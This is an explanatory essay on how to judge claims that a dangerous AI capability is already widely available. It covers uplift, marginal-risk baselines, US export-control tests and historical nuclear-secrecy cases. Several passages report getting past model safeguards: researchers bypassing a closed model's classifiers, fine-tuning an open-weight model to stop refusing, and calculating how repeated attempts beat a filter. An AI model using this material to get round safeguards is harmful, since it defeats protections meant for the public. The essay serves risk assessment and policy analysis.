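# What evidence shows that a dangerous AI capability is already widely available

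## The claim that others can already do it, and what depends on it

Before releasing a new AI model, many developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone do serious harm. The evaluator may give the model hacking puzzles, ask it to find the mistakes in a virology protocol, or measure how far its arguments move people's political opinions. The result is usually a score, which alone is little help in judging how much the model's release would change. If a model can find serious flaws in software, that ability may be new, or it may be one that any competent security engineer with a free tool has had for years. In the second case, releasing the model changes much less.

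An availability claim is a statement that people outside a given developer can already do a certain dangerous thing, with or without AI. Developers, critics and governments often use such claims to argue that a release changes little. Companies have relied on them to publish models and, in one case, to fight a government order. Some of these claims are true, but they are easy to make loosely because "others", "already" and "do" can each mean several things.

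### Why a score needs a comparison

Code World Model, a fairly small model that Meta built for programming, solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection of problems from professional hacking competitions. It had ten attempts at each. Whether this result is alarming depends on what other available models can do. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), three models that anyone could already download solved 7, 10 and 11 of the same challenges. They served as the baseline, which is what an evaluator compares a model against.

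A baseline can also be a person with ordinary tools. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington research institute, compares what an actor already has to a ladder, and the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. The ladder consists of expertise, money, materials, staff and an audience. A model adds rungs, but the same rung may take a novice much closer to the gate and make no difference to a state laboratory that has long had it. A propagandist with an excellent text generator still lacks a rung if he has no audience.

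Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with the baseline tools. In one study that CSIS cites, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (They wrote protocols; they did not make a virus.) Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio for such results:

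U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If 10 percent of novices complete a task with a search engine and 30 percent complete it when they also have the model, U is 3. If nobody completes it without the model, the denominator is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. But the ratio doesn't show how many people succeed without the model. A rise from 1 to 5 successes per thousand gives a U of 5, while a rise from 400 to 800 per thousand gives a U of 2 but adds a hundred times as many successes.

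Much published testing does not permit this calculation. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually stops once the harmful text appears. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that reports of these tests rarely include a comparison group that tried the same task with an ordinary web search. They recommend testing at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed along its answer.

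Uplift concerns a task, while marginal risk is the risk of harm that a model adds over a stated baseline, whether large or small. If ten models already write convincing scam emails for anyone who asks, an eleventh of the same quality may add little marginal risk, even though the total risk from scam emails may be large and growing. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate the total reliably.

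### Three forms of the claim

People who claim that a dangerous capability is already widely available may base this on public information, human skill or another AI model, and they do not always distinguish between these.

In biology, the claim that others can already do it usually rests on information being public. Under Microsoft's safety policy, a model counts as low risk if it answers questions about weapons only with "information that is already publicly available". The policy is excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agree that information relevant to biological weapons is on the internet, but add that novices can find it and adapt it to their own situation faster with AI than with internet searches alone. So the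 information can be widely available even when the ability to use it is not.

Studies of persuasion more often compare AI with people. One experiment in the survey by Bengio and colleagues, with 8,221 participants, compared AI-written political propaganda with real covert propaganda written by humans. The AI texts raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points and the human texts by 23. Propagandists could therefore already persuade about as well as the model, at least with a fixed piece of text in an experiment. The result doesn't show how many people have that skill or what an hour of their work costs.

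The third ground, that another model can already do the same thing, is common in cybersecurity. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

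Each form of the claim needs its own evidence. A web search can show that a fact is public, but only a trial with people can show that novices can act on it, and a claim about a rival model requires running that model on the same task. People often use evidence for one form to argue for another, most often by treating a public fact as proof that the skill to use it is also common.

### What people use the claim for

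The claim has four main uses, and the most consequential is to justify releasing a model. Whether the model is open-weight or closed then matters a great deal. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model (the learned numbers that determine its output), so its developer cannot recall it. Users reach a closed model only through its developer, who can monitor what they do and withdraw access. Claude Fable 5 is closed, so Anthropic could switch it off for every customer on a single day in June 2026. Nobody could do that to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model in 2025.

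Meta's argument for releasing Code World Model rested almost entirely on an availability claim. Meta found that the model added no risk of catastrophe beyond what existing models already posed, and "therefore" published the weights. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss, but put more effort into elicitation, the work an evaluator does to bring out what a model can do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained gpt-oss further, first to stop refusing and then to do better at biology and hacking. On one biology test with long written answers, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused to respond, while the version with extra training scored higher than the human experts.

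Even this strengthened version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on almost all of the company's own biology tests, and it was at most slightly ahead of the best open-weight models on biology. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated them. This makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was, so the conclusion still holds. Meta's comparison is harder to judge because it left out malicious retraining, on the assumption that a misuser would not be an expert in building language models. Its results therefore don't show whether Code World Model would have outperformed the others after such training.

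A developer may also use the claim to justify relaxing safeguards, the measures that stop users from using a model's dangerous capabilities. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones, such as a request to write ransomware. In a post on Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic explains that it wants to stop users from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It 
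treats finding flaws that other models or tools can already find as low-risk. Which requests it aims to block therefore depends on what other models and tools can do at the time.

Some companies have written the same reasoning into their general policies. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. But companies can loosen safeguards for other reasons. Anthropic later allowed a successor model to search for software flaws, though not to build the code that exploits them, and its *Made with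 Fable 5.1* explained that such work is valuable to defenders.

The claim's two remaining uses are to contest a restriction and to dismiss a warning. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 because, Fortune (2026) reported, it feared that users could get round the model's guardrails. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the capability in question was "widely available from other models". In the case of the warning, it was Anthropic that had raised the alarm; Goldman (2026) reported that the company had at first judged its Mythos class of models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding software flaws. The most prominent reply was *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which the security company AISLE reported that all eight other models it tested, some of them small and cheap, had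 detected the flaw used to showcase Mythos.

A mistake is harder to reverse in some of these uses than in others. A company can tighten a classifier again the next day, and a government can reimpose a restriction on a closed model, but a developer cannot recall model weights once they are published.

### The claim that only one model can do it

Developers also make the opposite claim, that people outside the company cannot do something or cannot do it as well. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic describes it as able to find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model". The evidence for either claim has to come from tests of what outsiders can do on the same task with their own tools and models.

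It is easier to prove that someone else has a capability than to prove that nobody else does. One sound demonstration is enough to show that someone else has it, though showing that it is widely available takes more. To show that nobody else has it, a developer has to test every serious rival and see each one fail, after elicitation as thorough as it gave its own model, because a rival may fail only because the prompt was poor. For example, an evaluator who had stopped at gpt-oss's first score on that biology test would have recorded a zero for a model that could outperform experts.

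Anthropic made both claims in the same post, and they do not contradict each other because they concern different tasks. It said that others could match the discovery of particular flaws, which it described as relatively simple, but that the finding and exploiting of flaws in general was unmatched. Neither claim can be understood without knowing which task it refers to.

### Five questions for any such claim

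Whether a capability is already available depends on who wants to use it. In a summary of a framework for judging open models, Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, notes that the analysis is very different for individuals and small groups than for state-backed attackers. A criminal gang may still be unable to use a technique that every intelligence service has mastered.

How much risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already on the market. Developers do not consistently specify which they use. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, as METR quotes it, refers to the tools available in 2021. A model can be far more capable than those tools without adding anything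 to what a rival's model released last month can do.

Meta also tested its four models on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers. The evaluators told the models what kinds of flaw were present, and when a model failed at a step, they gave it the answer and let it continue. On average the models completed between 41 and 54 percent of the steps, but none of them took over a machine. These results could be used to call the skill common or rare, depending on whether one cites the steps completed or the machines taken over. An attacker needs end-to-end capability, the ability to carry a task from its real starting point to its result without being given the intermediate steps.

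Whether others can already do something depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that came to light in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding it then, and no other tool could, this would have been a serious breach. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour by the same model gives an attacker nothing. In AI, the date matters most because of the lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

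It also matters who supplies the proof. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran the tests that supported their own decisions, and AISLE, which disputed how exceptional Mythos was, runs its own flaw-finding system. Having a stake in the outcome doesn't make their results wrong, but a company seldom has full knowledge of a competitor's model or the safeguards around it, and outsiders can seldom repeat the comparison. The burden of proof determines who should lose the argument when good evidence is lacking, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on it.

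## What "widely available" means

Whether a dangerous capability is "widely available" depends on what the speaker means by the phrase. Anthropic called Fable 5's ability to find certain software flaws "widely available", meaning that members of the public could get the same result from other companies' models. Other people use the phrase for things that only a well-funded team could do after months of work.

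A capability is available to a group of people if they can get past any barriers and produce the dangerous result with the money, skill and equipment they have or can get, often enough to make it worth trying. It is widely available if this is true of many people, including some with few resources.

Any one of these conditions can rule a group out. A criminal gang can afford a hacking tool that costs a few hundred dollars to run, but probably not one that costs several million. A cheap tool may still need an expert to set it up or to notice when its output is wrong. Reliability matters most to people who get only one chance. An attacker who scans thousands of websites can use a method that works once in a hundred tries, but someone who would be arrested after the first failure cannot. The barriers include refusals, identity checks and the risk of getting caught.

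Because money can buy hardware and hire experts, and an AI model can replace some skill, the conditions partly substitute for one another. They can still be put on a rough scale:

| Level | Who can use the capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One laboratory | The staff of the organisation that developed it | An AI model that its developer has not released |
| 2. Selected outsiders | Organisations that the developer has vetted | Claude Mythos 5 |
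| 3. States | Governments with large budgets, industry and specialists | Hydrogen bombs |
| 4. Well-funded groups | Skilled teams that can pay for equipment | Running one of the largest open-weight models in private |
| 5. Specialists | A competent professional with ordinary tools | Attacking a software flaw that is already public |
| 6. Novices | Almost anyone, today | Producing a convincing scam email |

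The order is not strict, because a developer may give a vetted company a model that a hostile state cannot get. "Others can already do it" is true from level 2 onwards, but "widely available" describes only levels 5 and 6 well.

### The export-control test

US export law has a formal procedure for judging availability claims. If American companies need a licence to sell a machine abroad, but the buyer can get an equally good one elsewhere, the licence requirement costs the companies sales without keeping the machine from anyone. The companies can then ask the Commerce Department to find that the machine has "foreign availability". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations) sets out the rules, which apply only to items controlled for national security reasons and exempt some encryption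 products from mandatory review.

A claim must meet four criteria:

- **Available in fact.** The country in question makes the item itself or can get it from a third country. For most countries, an item ordinarily does not count if buyers need a national-security licence from a government that coordinates its controls with the United States.
- **From a foreign source.** The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
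- **In sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the American control ineffective. For countries on a special list, which includes China and Russia, this means enough to meet their military needs.
- **Of comparable quality.** The item has the characteristics that the control list specifies. It also resembles the American item in function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and anything else relevant to the reason for the control.

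Companies can support a claim with catalogues, sales receipts, shipping documents, photographs or an eyewitness report of the machine in operation. To show comparable quality, they can supply a sample or a comparison by an independent laboratory. Under the rules, a single piece of evidence is usually not enough to meet a criterion. If the evidence does not support the claim, the Bureau of Industry and Security returns the claim with reasons, according to its guide for exporters, *Office of Technology Evaluation*.

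The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, gathers further evidence on the company's claim from industry, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and State. It then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce, who normally has four months to decide. The president can keep a control in place even after a finding of foreign availability, but only for six months at first. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplier's country to end the availability. The bureau can reopen any finding when new evidence appears.

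A 2014 case shows how much work it can take to establish that a technology is available abroad. SEMI, a semiconductor trade association, claimed that China already made its own plasma dry etching equipment, which chip factories use to cut patterns into silicon. According to the Federal Register (2015), officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used a Chinese etching tool. The second visit was important because a machine can exist but not be good enough for production. In February 2015 the government found that foreign availability existed, and in May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the equipment eligible for a licence exception. Few companies seem to use the procedure. The Bureau's undated *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* estimated that there would be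 only two submissions, averaging 255 hours of work each.

The government restricted Fable 5 in a very different way. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order rested on other powers, which allow the government to set interim controls on emerging technologies and to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic made its availability claim in a public statement, and no official had to assess that claim against set criteria.

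### What the four criteria would mean for an AI model

Unlike the buyer of an etching machine, the user of a closed model never takes possession of it and gets only its answers. Lawyers have not settled whether the developer has exported anything by providing them, as the Harvard Law Review notes in an essay on the Fable 5 order. An availability claim depends on the answers, because someone who can get working attack code from a closed model has the capability for as long as the developer allows access. The best evidence that a model is actually available would therefore be a record of someone completing the task with an ordinary account opened from the country in question.

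The foreign-source criterion excludes suppliers that the US government could also restrict. Anthropic's first statement named only one rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which would have failed this test because it is American and the government could have restricted it too. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the government did go on to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic named later, is Chinese and would have passed, as would GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published the day after the order. When a developer is deciding how strict its own safeguards should be, every other developer counts as a foreign source, because the developer cannot restrict any of them.

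Foreign developers can also stop releasing open-weight models. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have speculated since early 2025 that China will eventually force its companies to close their models. That would stop new releases from those companies, but people would keep the weights they had already downloaded.

Quantity is less of a constraint for software, which costs almost nothing to copy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The computing power to run a model is scarce, and how much is enough depends on the harm. One successful run may find a software flaw, but a propaganda campaign needs fresh text every day. For countries on the special list, the export rules already take a sensible approach by measuring quantity against what the buyer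 needs.

Comparable quality is the hardest of the four to judge. An engineer can measure an etching machine's specifications, but two models may perform equally well on one task and very differently on another. The rule's last item, any attribute relevant to the reason for the control, helps identify which tasks to compare. If a government restricts a model because of its hacking ability, a rival has to match it at hacking, and a similar score on a general intelligence test is weak evidence of comparable quality. The rival also has to perform the task when asked. Open-weight models are easier to compare because anyone can download the weights for free and test them.

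The US government once wrote an availability test specifically for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted all open-weight models and any closed model "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models". The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that published software is outside the export regulations anyway.

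This test was simpler than Part 768 because it did not require a foreign source. Its weakness was that "less powerful" treats power as a single quantity. A closed model could be weaker than the best open-weight model overall and still be better at the one task that worried the government. The rule is now defunct, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule*.

### Whether public facts add up to a capability

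Part 768 works best for manufactured goods. But many availability claims are about knowledge, and the two best-known attempts to test such a claim concern nuclear weapons.

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out how far a country could get with public information alone. It asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics, to design a nuclear weapon from the open literature. A third young physicist, Robert Selden, joined them in 1965. The National Security Archive (2025) has published records of the project. The physicists had to avoid classified material, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's expression would give away an answer.

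By the end of 1966 they had a final design for a plutonium weapon, detailed enough for a machine shop to work from. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at the laboratory, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

Public information was enough for a credible design, but it did not make a weapon available to everyone who could read it. The physicists used the laboratory's computers for their calculations. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known.

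They also did not have to make any plutonium. The project's report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. This puts the weapon at level 3 of the scale, within reach of a state. Selden later thought that a terrorist group could manage it too, but only one with great technical skill and "a lot of resources".

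A court faced a similar question in 1979, when the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The defence argued that the article contained only information that was already public and that any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had this information or could get it.

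In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren disagreed and temporarily banned publication. He found that the article contained essential concepts that had not been made public. Even if some of the facts were public, he wrote, Morland had needed expertise to recognise the relevant ones, ask the right questions and guess correctly. Warren accepted that building a hydrogen bomb took a large industry and a team of capable scientists, but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and so get a bomb sooner.

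Warren also pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first test, even though the defence described the information as easy to obtain. But most countries lacked the necessary industry, so few would have had the bomb even if the design had been common knowledge.

By June the defence had better evidence. Two secret reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the essential concepts. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, also said in a recording by MPR (1979) that a Milwaukee newspaper had sent a reporter to look for the secret in public libraries. Warren kept the ban in place. In his June ruling (1979), he held that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any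 foreign scientist or agent had obtained the information. He considered the newspaper's articles too speculative to count.

The judge's ruling on the library reports settles their legal status but not whether the capability was available. A foreign physicist who had read them would have known the secret, whatever the court called them. The judge's point about speculation is stronger. Someone who reads five conflicting guesses still has to find out which is right, and an accurate account saves him that work. Even a short account can save a lot of it. According to one affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret was in just eleven lines of Morland's manuscript.

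The defence's claim did become true in the end. Newspapers published letters from outsiders that revealed the secret or showed where to find it, and the government gave up. The magazine printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

Someone who argues that a capability is available because the facts are public therefore has to show how much work it takes to turn those scattered facts into a usable result, and who can do that work. This is especially important for AI because much of what people use language models for is finding the relevant facts, discarding the wrong ones and putting the rest together. A model can thus add risk even if every fact in its answer is public. In biology, laboratory skill is a further obstacle.

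### Hard cases

Some models are free to download but expensive to run. Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which requires about ten of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips. A well-funded group can buy or rent that hardware, but most individuals cannot.

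They can, however, pay a hosting company to run such a model for them, and many people do. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. But a host can monitor its customers and cut them off, just as the developer of a closed model can. Kimi K3 is therefore at level 4 of the scale for private use, but closer to level 6 for anything that a host will tolerate or fail to notice.

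Other models are open only to vetted partners. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations when it released the model in June 2026, DW reported. Under Part 768, an item that buyers can get only with a cooperating government's licence ordinarily does not count as available. By the same reasoning, a vetted-only model is not available to anyone the vetting keeps out. Vetting can fail, though, if a partner's employee misuses the access or a thief steals the password. Rival developers also learn from the release that the capability is possible, which was one of the advantages the Livermore physicists had.

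The last hard case is a safeguard that often fails. Anthropic distinguishes between a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities, and a narrow one, which works only in specific circumstances. It believes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. But a narrow jailbreak shows only that users can get what it unlocks, not everything the safeguard is meant to block.

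It also matters how often an attacker can try. If each attempt has the same chance p of getting past the safeguard, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard stops 95 percent of attempts, an attacker who can try fifty times has a 92 percent chance of getting through. If the developer closes the attacker's account after three attempts, the chance is 14 percent. The same safeguard can be almost useless or fairly strong, depending on how closely the developer monitors its users. When people run an open-weight model themselves, the developer can't monitor attempts or close accounts, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing altogether, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

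The safeguards on rival models matter for the same reason. According to Anthropic, other public models found the flaws in the Fable 5 case without a jailbreak, so ordinary users could have found them too. If those models had refused, Anthropic would also have had to show how easily a user could get around the refusal.

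## Choosing what to compare a model with

Two people can agree on what outsiders are already able to do and still disagree about how much risk a new model adds. Marginal risk is the result of a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

Both terms are expected harm over some period, such as dollars of damage a year. Only the second depends on the baseline, so it can be large or small depending on which state of the world the developer chooses to compare with.

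Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a new model would bring the yearly damage from ransomware attacks on small firms to $180 million, and that the developer's policy allows a release to add at most $20 million. The model passes only if the damage without the release would be at least $160 million, so the same model can pass or fail depending on what the developer compares it with.

| Baseline | Yearly damage under the baseline | Added by the new model | Result |
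|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | $100 million | $80 million | Fails |
| Technology as of 2023 | $110 million | $70 million | Fails |
| The developer's own last model | $150 million | $30 million | Fails |
| A competitor's model | $165 million | $15 million | Passes |
| The best model now available | $175 million | $5 million | Passes |

"Best" here means most useful to an attacker, which need not be the model with the highest general scores.

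The limit is in dollars because percentages can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes, for example, that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### What each baseline leaves out

A baseline without AI shows how much harm AI as a whole has added. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built one for each of nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated the number of attackers, how many attacks each made per year, the chance that an attack succeeded and the damage it did, assuming the attackers made little or no use of AI. They then estimated the same quantities for attackers using the best AI of the time. The estimated risk was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures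 because the method is new and relies heavily on estimates by experts and by language models imitating experts.

In the ransomware example, the $100 million could come from 50 gangs that each attack 20 times a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do $2 million of damage per success. If the new model raises these figures to 60 gangs, 25 attacks each and a 6 percent success rate, the damage is $180 million. The total rises by 80 percent even though no single factor rises by more than 25 percent. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

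This no-AI baseline can overstate the newest model's effect because it includes harm added by earlier models, which may be most of the total. Some risks have no such baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper to the cyber study, notes that there is none for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. That cannot happen without AI, so all of the risk is added risk.

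Developers can also fix the baseline at a particular date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reported in June 2025 that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account. A fixed date makes results comparable across releases. But it ignores all later changes, including better defences and new non-AI tools, so a model may look dangerous because it can do something that a free program has done for years.

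Comparing a new model with the best one now available shows what its release would change. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, recommends this kind of comparison. It covers only the additional risk that a model introduces, and it recommends that developers take account of the models and other digital tools that attackers already have. This comparison doesn't show how high the risk has already become. A model that adds $5 million in damage gets the same result whether the existing damage is $1 million or $175 million.

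The developer's last model is the most convenient baseline because the developer already has full access to it. Outside evaluators can use it too, as in a 2024 test, cited by Williams and colleagues, in which the UK's AI Security Institute compared an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version. But using this baseline means assuming that the last model was acceptable, and it lets a developer pass by splitting a large increase in damage into smaller ones. The model in the table fails because the damage is $30 million higher than under its predecessor. If the developer had released it in two stages that added $15 million each, both would have passed.

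A developer that uses a competitor's model as the baseline can choose which competitor. If it chooses the least careful one, it will find that its own model adds little to what is already available.

The table leaves out human experts because they are a baseline for performance on a task, not for what is already widely available. An evaluator gives the same problem to a model and to some specialists and compares the results. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* reviewed 113 such comparisons and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the differences reliably. Even a careful comparison doesn't account for how rare the experts are. If only a thousand people can plan a certain attack, a model that plans it no better than they do may still greatly increase the number of people who can, even though it doesn't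 make the best attackers more capable.

### A framework for assessing marginal risk

Much of the debate about baselines began over whether developers should publish model weights. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, argued that the critical question was the marginal risk of open-weight models relative to closed models or existing technology. A model can add little risk over one of these baselines and a lot over the other.

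A few months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, which they based on methods from computer security. It has six steps:

1. **Threat.** Describe the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be and with what resources.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm there is without open-weight models.
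3. **Existing defences.** Establish what already protects people from it, such as spam filters or laws.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open-weight models add, given the existing risk and defences.
5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the assessment takes for granted and what could change it.

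The steps about defences are easy to overlook. A researcher who shows that a model can write convincing phishing emails has shown that the threat is real, but not that more people will fall victim to it. Email filters may catch the model's emails as often as they catch those written by people. The risk with the model, the first term of the subtraction, therefore depends on both the model and how the rest of society responds.

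Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different kind of harm, and found six of the assessments incomplete. They stress that this does not make the studies wrong, but it does mean that the studies cannot show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk.

The researchers also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, had long been available to attackers, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already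 generated more than 100,000 of them. But open-weight models made it much easier for people without any skill to produce images of a specific person, and the researchers saw no easy defence. So a new model may add considerably to a harm that is already common.

The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024 and rested partly on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic has since expressed alarm about its Mythos models, which is a good reason to recheck that assumption before relying on the judgement.

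The framework has limits, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it covers only kinds of harm that people have already thought of. It also leaves open which baseline to use. An assessor may compare a release with the present situation or with a hypothetical one, such as the developer offering the same model only through its own service.

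### Companies that do not name their baseline

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga call a baseline "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI, for example by stopping at the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if it includes the riskiest models already available. They found in their review that companies do not consistently say which baseline they use.

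Amazon's policy, as Williams and colleagues quote it, is to look for a material improvement over "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If "existing tools" includes other companies' chatbots, the baseline rises whenever one of those companies releases a more dangerous model. If it doesn't, the baseline is close to a world without AI. In the ransomware example, the two readings differ by $75 million, enough to turn a clear failure into a clear pass.

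Other companies are more explicit about what they compare a model with. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft includes currently available open-weight models in the comparison, and Meta asks whether a model lets people do something they could not already do with existing resources, including other frontier models. Someone who reads that a model from each company "adds little risk" needs to know what each company used for comparison before comparing the two statements.

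Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest, because the total risk depends on every developer's models, so no company can reduce it alone.

### How small increases add up

Models that each add only a little to what is already available can together raise the risk a great deal, even if no single release crosses the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

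If each new model may be up to 5 percent riskier than the best one available, and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is 1.05^n times the starting level. After twelve releases it is 1.8 times that level, although every release complied with the rule. Now suppose the baseline stays at the starting level and no model may exceed it by more than 20 percent. With the same 5 percent increases, the third release brings the risk to 1.16 times the baseline and is allowed. The fourth would bring it to 1.22 times, so it is not allowed.

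Releases may add less risk than the rule allows, so 1.8 times the original risk is the maximum after twelve releases. Fixing the allowance in absolute terms would slow the increase but not stop it. If each release could add 5 percent of the original risk, twelve could raise it to 1.6 times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It especially criticizes judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

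Risk can also build up because more companies are taking it, even if no model is more dangerous than the last. In the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter imagined three companies that each had an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever company got there first would have only a 10 percent chance of having made its system safe. The chance of disaster is then

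0.9 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 89 percent

With two companies the risk would be about 86 percent, compared with about 89 percent with three, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. But because the companies are identical, each can truthfully say that it adds less than 3 points to the risk from the other two. Together, those contributions would account for less than 9 of the 89 points. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the companies could agree to stop, and most of the reduction in risk would have to come from such an agreement.

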